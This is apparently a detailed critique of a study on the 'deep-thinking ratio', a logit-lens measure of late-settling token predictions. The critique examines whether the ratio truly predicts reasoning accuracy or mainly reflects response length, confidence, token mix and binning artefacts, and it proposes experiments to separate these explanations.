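- Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between a uniform prediction, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and the model's own prediction.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Settings with a negative correlation |
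| --- | --- | --- |
| DTR | 0.687 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| Fewer tokens | 0.594 | 3 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 | 4 |
| Log probability | 0.527 | 5 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 | 10 |

The "fewer tokens" measure is the token count with its sign flipped. DTR's two negative correlations were both on AIME 2024, at −0.657 for Qwen3-30B and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. Getting 30 positive correlations out of 32 would be surprising if DTR had no relation to accuracy, even though the settings share models and questions and so are not independent tests.

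The perplexity results look wrong. Negative perplexity ranks responses in the same order as log probability, so both measures should put the same responses in the same bins. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation is 0.616 for log probability and −0.677 for negative perplexity, a difference of 1.29. With five bins in a fixed order, rescaling the horizontal axis can change a correlation by at most √1.5, or about 1.22. The differences in two other settings also exceed this limit. Chen and colleagues therefore can't have calculated both sets of correlations as they describe, and their confidence baselines need rechecking.

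### What five points can show

With five data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The deep-thinking ratio exceeds that threshold in 12 of the 32 settings, self-certainty in 11, and fewer tokens in 8. A single correlation of 0.687 from five data points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.98.

Chen and colleagues average their results over 30 random seeds. This reduces the noise from sampling responses, but each mathematics benchmark still has only 30 questions. Some noise seems to remain, because for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on HMMT 2025 they report a correlation of 0.941 in the main experiment and 0.895 in the comparison of distance measures. They tested other settling thresholds in only one of the 32 settings, where the correlation nearly vanished at the lowest threshold.

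A correlation across bins doesn't show how much accuracy changes with the deep-thinking ratio. Accuracies of 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64% in five evenly spaced bins give a correlation of 1, and so do accuracies of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Averaging within bins also hides the variation among individual responses, so the correlation can be strong even if the ratio is a poor predictor of whether an individual response is correct.

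Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) test a related measure in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*. They record the first layer at which the logit-lens prediction becomes confident (its entropy falls below a threshold) and average this depth over the response. Unlike DTR, their measure doesn't compare the middle layers with the final one. In 8,000 responses to mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model without reasoning training, accuracy rose steadily from 17% in the bin with the shallowest average depth to 41% in the bin with the deepest. But the AUC was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the rank correlation between average depth and correctness across individual responses was about 0.15.

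DTR may predict correct answers better than this on reasoning models, but we can't tell from the binned correlations. Chen and colleagues could find out by calculating an AUC for individual responses from the data they already have.

### Whether the bins mix easy and hard questions

Chen and colleagues write that they binned responses following Gema and colleagues, who ranked responses within each question, so every question counted equally at every rank. With 25 responses per question, Chen and colleagues could have put five from each question in each bin. But they say only that they divided the sampled responses into five bins, without specifying whether they did so separately for each question.

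Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 20 times out of 25 and a hard one 5 times out of 25. The responses to the easy question all have a higher DTR than those to the hard one, but within each question, DTR has nothing to do with being right. If we pool the 50 responses and divide them into five bins of ten, we get:

| Bin | Responses from the hard question | Responses from the easy question | Accuracy |
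| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest DTR) | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| 5 (highest DTR) | 0 | 10 | 80% |

The correlation is about 0.95 with evenly spaced bins. If we instead form the bins within each question, every bin has an accuracy of 50%, so there is no trend.

A ratio that only distinguished easy questions from hard ones could help someone decide which answers a person should check, but not which of several answers to the same question to choose. It would also be an odd measure of effort, since it would be highest on the questions that needed the least effort. The same uncertainty applies to the other measures in the experiment, because the researchers binned them the same way.

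### Shorter answers as a rival predictor

Early-settling text lowers DTR, so a high ratio could partly reflect a short response. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that longer traces were associated with lower accuracy in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models, so any measure that favours short responses would have some success at predicting correct answers on these benchmarks.

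Chen and colleagues dismiss the flipped token count as a purely post hoc adjustment. That objection is reasonable for a measure of effort but weaker for a predictor of correct answers, because earlier research, including *Don't Overthink it* (2025), had already found that shorter attempts at a question were more often correct. Someone could therefore have chosen to flip the sign before seeing these results.

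The next table shows the study's correlations for each model variant, averaged over the four benchmarks. The averages were calculated from the study's main results table.

| Model variant | DTR | Self-certainty | Fewer tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 0.76 | 0.86 | −0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
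| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Fewer tokens is the best predictor of the three for four of the eight variants, and DTR for two. All three negative correlations for fewer tokens come from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Without that variant, the average correlation is 0.75 for fewer tokens and 0.68 for DTR. DTR's higher average therefore depends on one variant. This doesn't prove that length is the better predictor, because dropping a variant after seeing the results favours the measure that did poorly on it. That variant may differ because a capable model at low effort stops so early that more reasoning would usually help.

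DTR's lead over self-certainty is also fragile, because almost all of it comes from two settings: the distilled Llama model on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-OSS-20B at low effort on HMMT 2025. In both, self-certainty had a strongly negative correlation and DTR a positive one. Across the other settings, both measures have an average correlation of 0.68. Avoiding strongly negative correlations is an advantage, but two settings are little evidence that DTR would avoid them elsewhere.

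The best evidence that DTR isn't just a proxy for short responses comes from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Its longer responses were more often correct on three of the four benchmarks, yet DTR still correlated positively with accuracy on all four. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, the correlation with accuracy was 0.682 for token count and 0.976 for DTR.

Confidence could explain this result instead, since self-certainty did even better for that variant. The way DTR is calculated also links it to confidence. If a middle layer splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, its divergence from the final layer is 0.15 when the final layer gives one of them 90%, but 0.31 when it gives that token 100%. So even if the middle-layer predictions stay the same, a more confident final prediction diverges from them more, which makes the token more likely to settle late and could raise DTR.

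Chen and colleagues don't report any analysis that holds length or confidence fixed. A related study, Mallappa's *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), shows how much such controls can matter. It examines DeepConf, which averages the model's confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens and scores each response by its lowest window average. Mallappa had a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion weights answer each of 500 mathematics problems 16 times, then compared correct and wrong responses to the same problem.

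To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length, fitted a line predicting one from the other, and kept only the part of the score that the line didn't explain. The results, as AUCs, were:

| Benchmark | Shorter response | DeepConf score | DeepConf score with length removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 0.715 | 0.585 | 0.486 |
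| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.520 |

Once the effect of length was removed, DeepConf did no better than guessing. This is partly because DeepConf uses the window with the lowest confidence, which tends to be lower in a long response just by chance. DTR is an average, so it doesn't have that problem. But the model's mean confidence over the whole response also predicted correct answers only about as well as chance after length was removed. Mean confidence is nearly the same measure as self-certainty, except that it is calculated over the 20 most likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

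However, a score based on rapid fluctuations in confidence from token to token kept an AUC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks. The study covers one small model, and only 127 of the 500 problems had both correct and wrong finished responses to compare, so we can't infer from it what would happen to DTR in GPT-OSS-120B. But anyone with the DTR data could run the same test. Wang does something similar on ARC puzzles, using regressions that control for trace length, model and individual puzzle.

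### Choosing answers with Think@n

Chen and colleagues also put DTR to practical use. A common way to improve accuracy is majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer wins. Their method, Think@n, tries to keep only the better responses:

1. Start 48 responses to the question and stop each one after 50 tokens.
2. Calculate the DTR of each 50-token opening.
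3. Finish the 24 responses with the highest ratios and abandon the rest.
4. Take a majority vote among the 24 finished answers.

They compared it with a vote among all 48 answers and with two other ways of choosing 24. Self-Certainty@n works like Think@n but ranks the openings by self-certainty. Short@n votes among the 24 shortest responses, so the others have to keep running until those 24 have finished. The results, averaged over ten trials, were:

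| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium: all 48 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | – |
| Short@n | 87.3% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 73.3% | 10–18% |
| Self-Certainty@n | 87.3% | 91.3% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 49–51% |
| Think@n | 94.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 74.7% | 48–49% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking: all 48 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 67.8% | – |
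| Short@n | 90.0% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 68.2% | 7–9% |
| Self-Certainty@n | 86.7% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 68.2% | 49–50% |
| Think@n | 90.0% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 49–50% |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote in all eight comparisons with about half the tokens. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B used 155,400 tokens per question with Think@n and 307,600 with the full vote. Think@n also matched or beat the other two methods everywhere except on GPQA Diamond with GPT-OSS-120B, where Self-Certainty@n scored 1.3 points higher.

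The differences are small. Each question on a 30-question benchmark counts for 3.3 points, so the two-point gain over the full vote on AIME 2025 is less than one question per trial. The largest gain in points on any benchmark, for Qwen3-4B on HMMT 2025, is about one question. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the gains are roughly two questions for GPT-OSS-120B and four for Qwen3-4B.

The baseline also varies. In the main comparison, the full vote by GPT-OSS-120B scored 92.7% on AIME 2025. In another experiment in the same paper, using the same number of tokens, it scored 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across trials. That 2.7-point difference is larger than Think@n's two-point gain. Think@n never scored below the full vote, and I'd put more weight on that than on the size of any one gain, although both models answered the same questions.

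Halving the compute isn't evidence for DTR either, because abandoning any 24 responses would save about as much. The natural comparison is a vote among 24 responses chosen at random, which would use slightly less compute than Think@n. Chen and colleagues report that Think@n's lead over an ordinary vote grew as the number of responses rose from 16 to 48, but their main comparison doesn't include an ordinary vote among 24 responses.

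Mallappa's results suggest that such a vote would be hard to outperform. In a simulation on MATH-500, sampling fewer responses gave 90.0% accuracy with half the computation of the full vote, compared with 88.4% for the best method of stopping responses when confidence fell. The full vote scored 92.0%. On the grade-school problems, the methods were nearly equal.

### What the first 50 tokens can measure

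Think@n's results can't come from favouring short responses. Chen and colleagues don't discuss the length of the responses it kept, but their token counts imply that these were between average length and about 2% longer than average in all eight comparisons. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, for example, the 24 abandoned openings take 1,200 tokens, which leaves 154,200 tokens for the 24 finished responses, or 6,425 each. The average over all 48 responses is about 6,408.

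Using the ratio for only the opening of each response removes the length confound from Think@n but not from the main experiment, which used the ratio for the whole response. The opening ratio can't include later repetition or filler, so it may be only weakly related to the whole-response ratio. Chen and colleagues don't report how closely the two agree.

Fifty tokens are less than 1% of an average GPT-OSS-120B response to an AIME 2025 question. In the two geometry responses that Chen and colleagues print, the model uses the opening to restate the problem and place the circles. Any effort it puts into solving equations or checking a result comes later. If Think@n works, the opening must predict how the rest of the response will go, for example because the model has set the problem up well.

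The opening of a response can contain information about the rest. Carlon and colleagues found that the first 64 tokens of a GPT-OSS trace are often enough to identify its effort setting. But the deep-thinking ratio of an opening is very noisy. If each token has a 16% chance of being deep-thinking, independently of the others, 50 tokens will contain eight deep-thinking tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Two responses with no real difference between them could therefore easily have ratios of 10% and 22%.

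Chen and colleagues tested several opening lengths with GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025:

| Tokens used to calculate DTR | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 94.7% |
| 100 | 92.0% |
| 500 | 92.7% |
| 1,000 | 92.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.0% |
| Whole response | 94.0% |

If DTR measured effort throughout the response, we would expect a longer opening to give a better estimate and make the selected answers more accurate. Accuracy doesn't rise with the length of the opening. But the accuracies differ by less than one question, so the experiment can't show that 50 tokens work better than 100 either. The 50-token opening was chosen for the main comparison partly because of this result, which makes its score on AIME 2025 a little optimistic. Response length also becomes a factor again with some of the longer openings. With 500 tokens, the kept responses were about 8% shorter than average.

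Meng and colleagues used their own depth measure to choose among 16 complete responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500, choosing the response with the latest average depth gave 63.2% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for choosing the most probable response and 71.6% for combining the two scores. Depth may therefore improve selection by probability, even if it predicts correctness poorly on its own. However, no bin of responses in their earlier test was more than 41% accurate, and a measure with an AUC of 0.6 could hardly raise that to 63%. The selection experiment presumably used different responses or settings.

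### Later uses of the ratio

Later studies have used DTR for other purposes without repeating the accuracy experiment. Yauw and colleagues found that it marks too many tokens to identify the important ones by itself, though their stricter settling rule contributes to this. They combined it with a statistical estimate of which tokens' final hidden states are most closely related to the correct answer. Between 63% and 94% of those tokens were also deep-thinking tokens, depending on the model and type of problem. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because 46% to 76% of all tokens in their models counted as deep-thinking.

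*GDTR*, by Cho, Kang and colleagues, adapted the deep-thinking ratio to a model that reads DNA. They found that the model's predictions settle about two layers earlier at splice sites, where a cell cuts and joins its RNA, than in the surrounding sequence. This supports using settling depth to study what a model does at each position, but it isn't evidence about whether a higher ratio makes an answer more likely to be correct.

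## What late-settling predictions reveal about computation

A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so a deep-thinking token takes the same amount of arithmetic as any other token at the same position. Chen and colleagues' premise that the layers after a prediction has settled involve relatively little computational effort is therefore wrong if taken literally. The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) measures when the final prediction becomes readable in the middle layers, and a prediction can become readable late for reasons other than greater reasoning effort.

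Settling depth would affect the amount of computation only if the model could skip the remaining layers once a prediction had settled. Hu estimated how much computation this could save if done perfectly. In the models that aren't mixtures of experts, the layers above the average settling layer held 7% to 24% of the parameters, so skipping them would save at most about a quarter of the computation per token. Even then, a response of 20,000 tokens would take far more computation than one of 4,000.

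### Ratio and count

Chen and colleagues print two responses to an AIME geometry problem for which the possible measures of effort give very different results. The wrong response had a lower DTR than the correct one (13.9% against 19.0%) but more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens. It was also 7.4 times as long, so it took at least 7.4 times as much computation, and somewhat more if we include attention. It began by misplacing the point where the circles touch, corrected that, and much later reached an equation it couldn't factor. It ended with 207, described in the response as a placeholder, instead of the correct answer, 293.

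Whether the wrong response involved more effort depends on whether effort means the total amount of late revision or the share of tokens that undergo it. DTR measures only the share, and a long response with a DTR of 14% can contain many more late-settling tokens than a short one with a DTR of 19%.

The number of deep-thinking tokens would be a better measure of that total, but it has the same weakness as the token count. In this pair, the lengths differ by a factor of 7.4 and the ratios by a factor of only 1.4, so length largely determines which response has more deep-thinking tokens. A model could raise the number by repeating a calculation, unless every token in the repeats settled early.

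### Higher effort, lower ratio

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, changing only the system prompt. On both benchmarks, higher settings had lower DTRs and better accuracy. This suggests that DTR doesn't measure effort in the everyday sense, because such a measure should rise when a user asks for more effort.

This reverses the pattern within each setting, where responses with a higher ratio were more often correct. Pooling responses from all three settings might produce a much weaker correlation, or even a negative one.

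They suggest that higher effort may move computation from depth to length. The model revises each token less in its deep layers but writes more tokens, so it does more work in total. They add that a longer response lowers the ratio by increasing its denominator.

The second point is incomplete, because extra tokens also add to the numerator. Suppose a low-effort response has 200 deep-thinking tokens out of 1,000, and a high-effort response has 1,500 out of 10,000. The ratio falls from 20% to 15% because only 1,300 of the additional 9,000 tokens, or about 14%, are deep-thinking tokens. If late settling were as common in the additional text as in the low-effort response, the ratio would stay at 20% at any length.

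Either the model writes a different mix of tokens at high effort, such as more connecting phrases and repeated checks, or its predictions for the same kinds of token settle in earlier layers. Only the second would be a real shift from depth to length. Researchers could distinguish the two by taking a low-effort response and running the same text through the model with the high-effort prompt. If DTR hardly changed, the effort setting would be affecting it mainly through what the model writes.

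Chen and colleagues warn that DTR might not be comparable across models or across modes of one model, so a higher ratio is not enough to show that one model thinks more deeply than another. I would extend the warning to comparisons between kinds of question, since algebra and biology questions also produce different mixes of tokens.

### What the last layers do

One possible reason for late settling is that the deep layers are still computing which token to predict. The best evidence for or against this comes from experiments that change the computation instead of only observing it.

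In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran prompts through Llama 3.1 70B, then again with one layer skipped. They measured how much this changed the later layers' contributions and the final prediction, mostly on ten grade-school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but mattered about as much for the prediction. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction separately, building little on one another's results.

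In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had little effect, except for a few at the very top. The researchers conclude that these layers refine the probabilities for the next token and don't compute results that later tokens can reuse.

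This supports part of the case for DTR, since late layers do useful work on the current prediction. But it is evidence against the idea that the model stores the result of private reasoning at a deep-thinking token. If the model works out "146" in its late layers, this probably helps it predict later tokens mainly because it has written "146" down.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models rely more on deeper layers for harder problems. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens. It didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of lookups a question needed. They used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small effect.

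The result is compatible with the link between DTR and accuracy. The depth score reflects influence on later tokens, which is small in the deep layers, while DTR reflects changes to the current prediction. The result does make it harder to assume that difficult problems need more depth. But small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation, so a fixed depth isn't inevitable.

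Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied how four older models answered multiple-choice questions. They found that the first half of the layers generally brought the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of the ranking, and the remaining layers determined which of them ranked first.

To check this without relying on a lens, the researchers took the hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they inserted it at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", so by then the hidden state already held a choice between particular answers.

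Late settling can therefore mark a real decision between candidates, but it may also happen just because the needed information becomes available only in late layers. For example, GPT-2 settled on "plasma" only in its last layers, although copying a word from earlier in the text isn't hard in any ordinary sense.

### Easy words and hard words

Some kinds of token settle later than others wherever they appear. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which each have 32 layers. Words like "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20.

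The layer at which a token emerged also depended on its position in the phrase. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token fact, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The first token settles most of the answer, which makes the rest fairly easy to predict.

DTR could therefore differ between two responses just because they contain different proportions of each kind of token. Suppose that 40% of numbers and symbols are deep-thinking tokens, but only 10% of other tokens are. A response with 30% numbers and symbols would have a DTR of 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%, and one with 13% would have a DTR of 13.9%. These match the DTRs of the two AIME responses, even though the example uses the same 40% and 10% rates for both.

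The invented rates are not evidence that the mix of tokens explains the link between deep-thinking tokens and accuracy, and the published extracts are too short to check. If the mix did explain most of that link, counting digits and equals signs might predict correct answers about as well as counting deep-thinking tokens. Outsiders could count digits and equals signs without access to the model's layers.

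The early settling of function words is consistent with the response that Chen and colleagues plotted, but not with the deep-thinking tokens that Yauw and colleagues found. Yauw and colleagues used a stricter settling rule, but that probably isn't the whole reason for the conflict. Gupta and colleagues also recorded when a token became the top prediction for the last time, and function words still came first.

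### Choices the model hasn't narrowed down

A token can also settle late because several continuations are plausible. Hu tracked the entropy of the logit-lens prediction across layers and found that it first rises, then falls sharply around the middle layers. The top token usually becomes fixed after that drop, which suggests that much of the late revision is a choice among a few remaining candidates.

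Under the default threshold, whether such a choice counts as settled can depend on the number of options. If the final layer puts all its probability on one answer, a middle layer that splits its probability evenly between two options diverges from it by 0.31 bits, and the token counts as settled. With four options, the divergence is 0.55 bits and the token doesn't count as settled. This may help explain why the answer "(D)" settled late in the plotted response.

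The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so the same numbers apply with the layers swapped. If each middle layer puts all its probability on one of four suitable words, and the final layer spreads its probability evenly over all four, the token counts as deep, even though the prediction has become less certain and there was no hard problem to solve.

I doubt this kind of uncertainty explains most of the correlation between DTR and accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, more confident responses were generally more accurate. If deep-thinking tokens mostly marked uncertain predictions, a high DTR should therefore be associated with wrong answers, but it was usually associated with correct ones. Uncertainty could still add noise or explain the negative correlations in particular settings.

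### When the lens misreads a layer

The logit lens may miss a prediction that a middle layer already contains. Gupta and colleagues compared it with the tuned lens and found that the logit lens gives common tokens far too little probability in the early layers. Function words are common tokens, so their predictions would seem to settle later than they do. This could explain some of what Yauw and colleagues found, but the logit lens becomes more accurate with depth, so the error may matter little in the last 15% of the layers.

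Normalisation could matter more. Csordás and colleagues observed that hidden states grow rapidly from layer to layer. The formula that Chen and colleagues give omits normalisation. If their code does too, a prediction could appear to settle just because the hidden states have grown.

For instance, take a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens in which one token scores 15 points above all the others, which are tied. Softmax gives it a probability of 94%. If we halve every number in the hidden state, the lead shrinks to 7.5 points and the probability falls to about 0.9%, so the token goes from settled to unsettled. Hu and Yauw and colleagues both normalise the hidden states, so their results don't have this problem.

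### Differences between models

In Hu's results, the share of late-settling tokens ranged from 33% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. Differences in architecture can't fully explain this range. A version of the same Llama model trained on R1's reasoning traces has the same layers and nearly the same input embeddings, but more than half of its tokens settled in the top quarter of its layers.

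Further training might have made the model keep revising its predictions into later layers. But the base model had also got stuck repeating itself, and predictions of repeated text may settle earlier, as they did for the repeated answer in the response that Chen and colleagues plotted. So the difference between the two Llama models may come from the text they generated as much as from how their layers process it.

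Meng and colleagues found a similar difference between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, the entropy of the lens prediction fell below 2.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) by layer 10. In the trained version, it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. However, their full set of plots covers only problems that the trained model solved and the base model didn't, so the contrast could partly reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

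Defining the deep region as a percentage of the layers seems reasonable, but it doesn't give two models the same baseline. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-weight one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the last few layers changed the hidden state more than the layers just before them did. A model whose last layers make large changes to every token's hidden state would tend to have a high DTR on easy and hard problems alike.

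### Other internal signals

The closest relative of DTR is the depth measure of Meng and colleagues, which records when the lens prediction becomes confident. Their experiment on choosing one of 16 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B also covered two benchmarks besides MATH-500 and a score based on final-layer entropy. The accuracies were:

| Score used to choose | MATH-500 | DeepMind500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
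| Likelihood | 68.4% | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| Final-layer entropy | 68.7% | 47.9% | 36.9% |
| Depth | 63.2% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Likelihood and depth | 71.6% | 54.8% | 36.2% |

On all three benchmarks, depth was the worst score by itself, but combining it with likelihood worked better than likelihood alone. Meng and colleagues conclude that depth contains information that final-layer entropy lacks. Their main evidence compares entropy with their full method, which repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and keeps promising versions, so both the search and the score differ. In the table, the search is the same, and depth combined with likelihood beats entropy by 3 to 7 points on mathematics but scores slightly lower on GPQA Diamond. A fair test would also combine entropy with likelihood.

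The experiment on which layers to measure is more convincing. It still used four layers to measure depth but moved them towards the input. On MATH-500, the full method's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.8%, below the 74.8% it reached without any depth score. Whatever the signal is, it seems to come from the later layers.

Mutual-information peaks, which Yauw and colleagues combine with DTR, are tokens whose final hidden states have an unusually strong statistical link to the correct answer. They make up only 1% to 3% of tokens, so they are much more selective than deep-thinking tokens. Typical peaks include "So", "Wait", "First" and "Total". Finding them requires the correct answer, so a model can't use them while solving a new problem. They are also unstable. When a model solved the same problem three times, only 9% to 28% of the peak tokens appeared in all three runs, depending on the model.

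Yauw and colleagues also report that problems a model genuinely solves have fewer peaks than those it solves by luck, but their counts suggest the opposite. Their 14-billion-weight Qwen model solved 188 of 200 grade-school problems in all three runs and the other 12 in none. They counted 68 of the 188 as genuinely solved because at least one peak recurred in every run, and the other 120 as solved by luck. But 106 of the 200 problems had no peaks in any run, and at most 12 of these were unsolved, so at least 94 of the 120 "lucky" problems had no peaks.

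Other researchers follow the hidden state along the text instead of up through the layers. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, divided each reasoning trace into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each segment. They then calculated three signals:

- Net change is the distance from the first segment to the last, divided by the number of segments.
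- Cumulative change is the sum of the distances between consecutive segments.
- Aligned change is the average cosine between each step and the overall direction from start to end.

They tested three reasoning models on science questions, AIME problems and route planning, with five attempts per problem. The average AUCs for telling correct traces from wrong ones were:

| Signal | AUC |
| --- | --- |
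| Cumulative change (less is better) | 0.74 |
| Aligned change | 0.73 |
| Net change | 0.71 |
| Angle between layers | 0.67 |
| Gap between the top two answer scores | 0.59 |
| Size of change between layers | 0.58 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.49 |
| Entropy of the answer | 0.44 |

Correct traces tended to move further from their starting point, and more directly towards their end, than wrong ones. The weaker results for change between layers are a reason to be cautious about depth signals, although neither of those two measures tracks predictions as DTR does.

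Length could explain a good part of the success of all three trajectory signals. Cumulative change adds up more steps in a longer trace. Net change falls with length unless the distance grows in proportion. Aligned change also falls with length. If the steps are equally long and at right angles to one another, the average cosine is 1 divided by the square root of the number of steps, or 0.5 for four steps and 0.25 for sixteen. Each signal therefore tends to favour short traces, which are often more accurate anyway.

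*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports larger changes in correct traces. This seems to conflict with the result for cumulative change, perhaps partly because Vilas and colleagues add up the changes over the whole trace, so a long wrong trace gets a high total. In the 2026 study, change over time separated correct from wrong traces in many layers, while change between layers did so only at a few depths. Both differences were much weaker in a model without reasoning training, and weaker on questions that mostly test knowledge. If the useful changes between layers occur at only a few depths, a fixed cut-off at 85% could miss them in some models.

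### Tests that could separate the explanations

A researcher could ask a model to complete "100 + 46 =" and "78 + 68 =". The prompts are almost the same length and the answer to both is 146, which a good model will be nearly certain of, but only the second sum requires carrying. If the answer settled later for the harder sum across many such pairs, late settling would depend on the calculation itself, since neither the type of token nor the entropy of the final prediction could explain the difference.

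For full responses, researchers could estimate how often each kind of token settles late at a given level of final-layer entropy, then use those rates to calculate the ratio expected from a response's mix of tokens. They could subtract this from the actual ratio and compare correct and wrong attempts of similar length at the same question. In the example with numbers and symbols, the adjusted ratios of both responses would be zero. If the adjusted ratio were still linked to accuracy, that would be good evidence that DTR provides information beyond token type and entropy. If it weren't, the raw ratio might still be a useful predictor, because writing more calculations could itself be part of solving the problem.

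Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens would show how much the results depend on the choice of lens. The researchers should train the lens on reasoning text from the same model, since it may fit other text poorly. They should also check for bias towards common words. Gupta and colleagues did this by retraining their lens with the weight of the word "the" reduced a thousandfold, and "the" was still one of the most common early predictions. Even a good tuned lens may extract information that the model hasn't yet turned into a prediction, so earlier settling under the tuned lens wouldn't prove that the logit lens was wrong.

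Skipping late layers on selected tokens could test whether the late computation matters, but checking only whether those tokens' predictions change would be circular. In GPT-OSS-120B, a deep-thinking token is one whose prediction is still far from the final one after layer 30, so skipping layers 31 to 36 is bound to change it. The researchers could avoid this by skipping the layers, keeping the original text, and checking whether the probability of the correct final answer changes. This would measure the effect of what the late layers pass on internally, which results from Csordás and colleagues suggest would be small.

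A second version would replace deep-thinking tokens with the tokens the model predicts without its late layers, then let it continue normally. For comparison, the researchers would replace early-settling tokens of the same kind with plausible alternatives. If changing deep-thinking tokens altered the final answer much more often, these tokens would be points where the reasoning could take different directions. If it made no difference, a high ratio of deep-thinking tokens would be little evidence of which parts of the trace the answer depends on.
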